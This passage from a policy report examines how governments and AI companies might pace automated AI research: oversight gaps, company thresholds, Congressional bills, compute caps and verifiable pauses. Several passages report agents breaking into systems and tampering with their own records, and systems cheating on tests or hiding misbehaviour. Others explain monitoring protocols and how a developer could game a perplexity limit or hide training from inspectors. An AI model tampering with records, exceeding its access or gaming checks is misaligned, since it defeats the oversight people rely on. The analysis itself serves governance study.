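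International agreements can take far longer. On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *The Science Diplomat* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Other negotiations may be faster, but an agreement on automated AI research would face a similar problem, because the countries doing the most of this research would lose the most from limits on it.

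The table compares these delays with two measures of how often companies release models. The leading companies each released a flagship model about every two months in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI took thirteen months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

| Response | Time | Releases by one company | Steps as large as GPT-5 to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report in New York | 3 days | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |
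| Incident report in California | 15 days | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, from first day to publication | 85 days | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Wait between quarterly summaries | 3 months | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| RAISE Act, from signature to taking effect | about a year | 6 | 1 |
| Illinois audits, from signature to the first year of audits | about 17 months | 8 or 9 | 1.3 |
| Autonomous weapons, from first talks to a draft text | 15 years | 90 | 14 |

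The last column matters more because most releases are too small to change what an institution should do. By that measure, the evaluators and reporting rules can still keep up, but a state legislature is roughly one generation behind. International talks at the pace of those in Geneva would be far too late.

A legislature doesn't have to pass a new law for every model. California's 15-day deadline applies even to models developed after the governor signed the law. An old law fails when its wording doesn't cover what has changed, for example, when its strictest duties apply only at release and the most important model is never released. Someone then has to notice the gap before legislators can start the slow work of changing the law.

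### Three harms from falling behind

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to increase the risks from advanced AI in three ways. Their paper's 22 contributors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

**People would have less time to adapt.** Dangerous capabilities would arrive years earlier, but the defences against them might not. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence, because a fix for a flaw is also software. In biology, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. A model that can help to make a pathogen might also arrive before companies have adequate safeguards against misuse.

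Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that understanding a new technology and working out how to respond already takes years. Faster progress might also push governments into hasty decisions, such as restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. But it might draw political attention and lead to reforms sooner.

**People would have less control over the research.** As they did less of it themselves, they would have fewer chances to catch mistakes and would gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the difference between the oversight research needs and what it gets the *oversight gap*. Suppose the work that needs checking doubles every six months, while people with better tools double how much they can check every year. If they can only just check everything today, in two years they will have 16 times as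 much work and four times the capacity, so three-quarters of the work will go unchecked.

Automation could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed records and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But someone still has to read the records. OpenAI was able to find the Medicare breach by looking back through its agents' runs, yet its security team recorded the breach as much as 54 days late. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Chan and colleagues, agents tried to tamper with their own records.

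**Checks on power would be weaker.** Courts, voters, and rival companies and states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace, and its rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent that. A company or small group with secret access to a powerful model could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Over a longer period, a government that automates its main functions would depend on fewer people, leaving fewer who could stop an abuse of power by refusing to take part.

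All three harms are still predictions, and Chan and colleagues stress how uncertain these predictions are. If AI systems surpass people in a few narrow fields first, society will have some warning. AI could also speed up safety research. The evidence is strongest for loss of control, because the two incidents of 2026 are small, real examples of agents acting outside their intended limits. The argument about power relies most on one actor getting far ahead of the others.

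### Would a lead grow or leak away?

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by about four months. That lead isn't decisive at today's pace, but it could become decisive if progress accelerated, even if the lag never grew longer.

Whether the loop accelerates affects the balance of power as well as the pace of progress. In the accelerating case from earlier, software becomes 512 times as good in about 17 months. Suppose a rival follows the same path four months later. If software was doubling every 4.5 months beforehand, the leader's software is 1.9 times as good as the rival's at the start. After 17 months it is about 23 times as good, because the leader made far more progress in its last four months than in its first four. In the fading case, where each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, the advantage from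 the same four-month lead shrinks to a factor of about 1.6.

In practice, the rival might not follow the same path. If the leader kept its best model for its own research, a rival without a similar model would also fall further behind in time. A rival with fewer chips might know every technique the leader uses and still be unable to run as many agents or experiments.

Ideas still spread as researchers change jobs, companies publish code, and competitors study each other's products. If someone stole the leading model, they would immediately have an equally capable one, but a thief with few chips could run only a few copies and would be slow to train a successor. The spread of ideas and models helps preserve the balance between companies and between states, but it also puts dangerous capabilities within reach of more people.

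The four-month estimate compares models that outsiders can use, so it may understate the real lead. OpenAI never meant to release its prototype, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic has an internal model, called Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. Outsiders can't tell how far ahead such models are. Secrecy that protects a lead from competitors, such as Anthropic's redactions, also makes it harder for the public to see that the lead is growing.

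### Does organisational change set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, more than progress in capabilities will. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they reject the idea that more capable AI will remove every obstacle. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years.

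They call existing institutions a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they don't treat institutional slowness as a reason for complacency. They ask how drug testing could become faster without losing its purpose. They also want society to invest more in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they consider the most neglected defence.

Much of this is compatible with the views of Chan and colleagues, who also accept that slow physical work and regulation could hold back the effects of even superhuman AI. Both groups want better evidence on whether AI can automate its own development. They disagree more on three other questions.

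One question, which motivated the shadow evaluations, is whether agents will soon be able to do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful than Chan and colleagues, who take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

They also differ on whether a small group could get far ahead. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences that work even when many people have them. Chan and colleagues worry about models that only a small group has. Both could be right at different times if powerful models stay inside one company for several important months before eventually spreading.

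Slow organisations delay the benefits of AI, but not the harms that can happen without anyone adopting it. A hospital, for example, has to change how it works before AI can improve its care. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian agency within about an hour early one morning, although nobody there had adopted it, and the government needed three months to find out and respond.

Kapoor and colleagues could fairly reply that the damage was small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Hugging Face also stopped a much more serious attack with its own staff and AI tools, without advance warning and before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. That is the kind of resilience Kapoor and colleagues recommend. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI agents, and a government agency that checks its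 warnings once a day would have been a much easier target.

Organisations also change at different speeds. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act before March, but the law had still not taken effect by August.

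## What could hold the pace to what institutions can handle?

Institutions could try to act sooner, or companies and governments could slow the research down. Chan and colleagues argue that either way, governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Such a measure needs a trigger that people can observe in time and someone with the authority to act on it. Its designers also have to expect work to move to places the rules don't cover.

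In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for a way to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026).

### Indicators of automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose indicators that would show how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people still oversee it. The easiest come from a company's own accounts: the number of researchers, the division of computing power between uses, and the capital share, which is the part of research spending that goes to computing and other equipment instead of staff. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75%.

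A rising capital share may mean that agents are replacing human labour, but the share also rises when a company buys chips for a larger training run. An auditor would therefore also need to know how much of the company's computing power goes to running agents.

Records of how researchers spend their time would help show whether anyone still checks the agents' work. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before. If they spend only twice as many hours reviewing it, each line gets a quarter of the review time it used to. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would worry most about combinations such as AI systems taking part in more high-stakes decisions while staff find more defects in AI-generated work.

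Companies would collect most of this data. Governments would build a confidential reporting system, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, and outside researchers would design the surveys and time-tracking software. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports and having independent evaluators examine the companies. OpenAI also supports legally requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its November report already covers researchers' time and the cost of agents relative to human labour.

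Another useful indicator is the date when a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which Brinsa points to and METR used in its assessment. This date would take almost no effort to report, and it puts a model that the company never releases on the same timeline as public models.

Indicators don't slow AI research by themselves, and industry-wide figures could hide the company automating fastest. If AI did 1% of the research with little supervision at each of five equally large companies, and that share then rose to 26% at one of them, the industry average would rise only to 6%. Companies could also define "high-stakes decision" or "research staff" in whatever way made them look best.

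Congress could get some of the missing evidence without a new law by subpoenaing Anthropic, which would let legislators see the material the company redacted from METR's assessment. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed this, and Mowshowitz endorses it.

### Anthropic's threshold

An indicator becomes a trigger once someone commits to a number. Anthropic has done this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

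- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The company can plausibly attribute this to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

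In November, the same week METR published its doubts about this judgment, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has already met it.

The disagreement is partly about wording. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI's contribution would then raise the pace only from 1 to 1.8, which falls short if AI has to explain the whole doubling. Anthropic has probably met the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling from all sources. The baseline also matters, because the policy uses the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, and part of Anthropic's measured acceleration may be a recovery from a slow stretch.

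Meeting the threshold would not automatically stop any research. METR calls it an early warning threshold, and Anthropic has a separate condition for slowing down. Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, Tom's Hardware reports. In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and said it would not release its stronger Model 2. It did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Meeting the threshold would probably matter mainly as a public admission that investors, employees and legislators could act on.

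Anthropic also writes the threshold, measures its own progress against it and can change it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. This change may well be an improvement, since the new wording covers the danger of a large acceleration before full automation, which METR had criticised the company in May for overlooking. But outsiders cannot prevent a less helpful change when the company next approaches a limit.

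### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that several AI companies agree to binding limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

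The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours. A company could calculate it as soon as pretraining ended, before teaching the model to work as an agent. The trigger would be a score below an agreed value on text the model had never seen. Someone would then have to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, which is much harder than calculating the score.

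Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure.

A developer could game this limit by making a model look worse than it is. For example, it could mix a little random guessing into the model's predictions, so that the correct next word gets 1/1.1 of its former probability. The model would still rank the possible words in the same order, but its loss would rise by log(1.1), or about 0.095. At the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since early 2026, that would hide about seven months of progress. An inspector could detect and undo this trick by running the model, but not from the score alone.

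Any general score might also miss the ability to do AI research, which matters most for the loop. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, about a month of progress, but did much better on the company's test of whether a model can substitute for its researchers. A limit on perplexity would therefore need to be paired with one based on how well the finished agent does research.

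Companies would also have to agree on all this. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has explained to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that an agreement among all the frontier developers will be very difficult to reach. Any company that stayed out could keep going, and a voluntary agreement gives nobody the power to stop it.

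### Three bills in Congress

A law could bind every company in the United States. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

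Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would then probably decide case by case whether to block a model, which is flexible but gives companies little idea in advance of what they have to prove.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This gives the government a clear point at which to act, but not if a company keeps its best model for its own research. Model 2 would presumably not need approval, although it is the kind of model most likely to speed up the loop.

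The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model long before its release. It would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher.

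Congress could shorten this delay by having the simplest powers take effect immediately. Inspectors need time to build expertise, but even before they have it, a company can report that its pace of progress has doubled. A law could also specify in advance what such a report would trigger, such as an outside evaluation within 30 days. Chan and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation, which would spare legislators from passing a new law during an acceleration. None of the three proposals is law yet, and any of them would need President Trump's signature.

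### OpenAI's restrictions as a test case

OpenAI restricted its own research after the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down the service that ran code during training, and later restored it with much tighter limits. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

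The company made these decisions alone and within days. It also designed its monitoring to trigger a pause faster. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.

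OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. A company whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year would make up for a one-off 20% increase in less than two and a half months. Because good monitoring doesn't have to delay a company for long, it is an easy safeguard to require, but it would do little to slow the loop.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. (Astra later became the first model the company rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026).) In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

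These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips before the new restriction. If Astra-class models had 100 units and lost 59, the other classes gained about 50. That was a 17.2% gain, so the other classes had started with about 293. The total therefore fell by only about 2%, from about 393 units to 384.

As OpenAI intended, the restriction kept a possibly dangerous model out of environments that might not contain it. But it barely reduced total computing, because researchers found other uses for the chips. OpenAI concludes that compute will naturally move to other research when new controls arrive, and wants discussions about pacing to cover where that compute should go.

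One week at one company can't show how a long restriction would work. Experiments on weaker models may also be less useful, so research could have slowed by more than 2%. Most of the Astra-class computing in the weeks before 7 August had gone to testing the new safeguards, so part of the fall may not have been a loss of ordinary research.

### Limits on experiment compute

A limit on total research computing would prevent this kind of substitution. A regulator could, for example, cap the chips a company uses for experiments and reinforcement learning once its progress exceeds twice the old rate. The cap would have to be severe. Under Redwood Research's formula, halving a company's algorithmic progress would require cutting its experiment compute by 79% if its research labour stayed the same. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal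 weights, the required cut would be two-thirds.

The regulator would also have to keep lowering the cap as better software let the same chips run more tests. The cap would hardly affect work such as fixing bugs and writing faster kernels.

Companies could get around the cap by changing what they call an experiment. A company might test a new training method on a model it sells and count the run as product development, or run research agents on chips it lists as serving customers. A cap on all the company's computing would avoid disputes over what counts as an experiment, but it would also leave less computing for the hospitals, businesses and others who use the models.

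### A pause that rivals can check

Anthropic argues that a halt by one company would only change who leads. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described the company as urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Pachocki did the same that month, on the day OpenAI published its figures on agent use, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

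Leaders of two frontier companies thus wanted a slowdown in the same month, but they might still pause at different times. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that when OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, Anthropic saw no need to. A joint pause would need a trigger that both companies had accepted beforehand, such as a doubled pace of progress or an agent escaping from its test environment. The companies or their governments would also have to agree on which work stops, who inspects it and what ends the pause.

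Hidden training is the hardest problem. Inspectors could find most large data centres, since Epoch AI already tracks 99 of them from outside. But they cannot tell from a building or its electricity use what the chips are computing. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers' requests.

Inspectors would therefore need records from inside the data centre. They could pick random hours on random chips and ask the company to show what each chip was doing. As with audits of code, 300 checks would probably hit a secret project that used 1% of the chips. The inspectors would still have to recognise the project from whatever records the company produced, and the method works only for chips that the company has declared.

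Undeclared chips could matter even if they were a small share of the total. One per cent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks is 157 megawatts, enough for about 73,000 chips at Colossus 2's ratio of power to chips, or two-thirds of that site's first batch. Better software would make hidden training easier every year. If training efficiency tripled, a secret project could get the same result with about 24,000 chips. A pause that stopped large training runs but allowed research on efficiency would get harder to enforce the longer it lasted.

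Countries would find this harder than companies do. A company can let a trusted evaluator in and redact what it publishes, as Anthropic did with METR. A government would have to admit inspectors who answer partly to a rival state, perhaps to data centres that also do military work. Counting chips and reading electricity meters would be less intrusive, but they can't distinguish training from ordinary use. Governments might start with them anyway, because an agreed count of chips would at least limit how large a hidden project could be.

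### Arguments against slowing down

A slowdown or pause could leave people waiting for treatments they need. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades.

How much people would lose from a pause in training depends on how fully they already use existing models. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities stayed at today's level. In Project Glasswing, the company's cybersecurity programme, for example, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. The bottleneck in cyber defence is now patching flaws rather than finding them. A pause in training would not delay those patches and would give defenders time to install them before a stronger model could help attackers.

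Rivals could catch up during a pause. If open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, OpenAI's two-week pause used up roughly a ninth of that lead, and a six-month pause would use up all of it. Moving ahead is harder than catching up, because a follower that copies the leaders would have less to copy once it drew level. Epoch AI points out that many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models built on the Transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with the most compute. But a rival with as many chips as the leader might be able to move ahead, so a pause needs to include every company with enough compute to take over the lead.

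Progress could also jump when a pause ends. If companies kept buying enough chips to increase their compute 2.5-fold a year, the first training run after a one-year pause could use 2.5 times as much compute as the last one before the pause, along with a year of untried ideas. Gains that would have come gradually, giving institutions some warning, would then arrive all at once. A permanently slower pace would avoid this, but companies and inspectors would have to maintain it for years.

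The power to stop research can also be abused. A government could block the models of a company it disliked and allow those of a company it favoured, or stop public releases while its own agencies kept using the most capable systems. A leading company could lobby for rules that mainly burden newcomers. An official who could halt any AI project without giving reasons would add to the concentration of power that Chan and colleagues fear.

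The power to order a halt would be harder to abuse if the government had to set out in writing when it applies, publish its reasons, submit to court review and apply the same limits to its own systems. But every extra step takes time. One compromise would let an official order an immediate halt that expires after a few weeks unless a court extends it. That would be quick enough to deal with an escaped agent, but a government could not use it to keep a rival's product off the market indefinitely.

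### Using automated research on safety

If agents can speed up safety research as much as other AI research, the field may not have to slow down so much. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, and could help solve alignment and defend against dangerous agents. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project suggests that automating safety research is realistic for problems with a clear score.

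Safety may still be harder to speed up than capability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure, because a system that hides its misbehaviour can seem to have improved. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but speeds up safety research by only 50%, two years will bring four years of capability progress at the old pace, but only three years of safety progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore want companies to track how much AI speeds up each kind of work.

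A restriction could help close that gap if the freed chips went to safety research. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved Astra projects into its more secure environments. Its August figures give only the overall rise for other model classes, so it is unclear how much of the freed capacity went to safety. A regulator could require a company to report this, or to reserve a share of the chips for safety research.

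The label would be hard to police, since the same research can improve both safety and capability. A better reward model, for example, catches more cheating and trains a more capable agent. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. People would still have to check the agents' safety results, because an agent that cheats on a coding test might also cheat on a test of its own honesty. A pause would give people time to check the backlog of results, provided the agents stopped adding to it.
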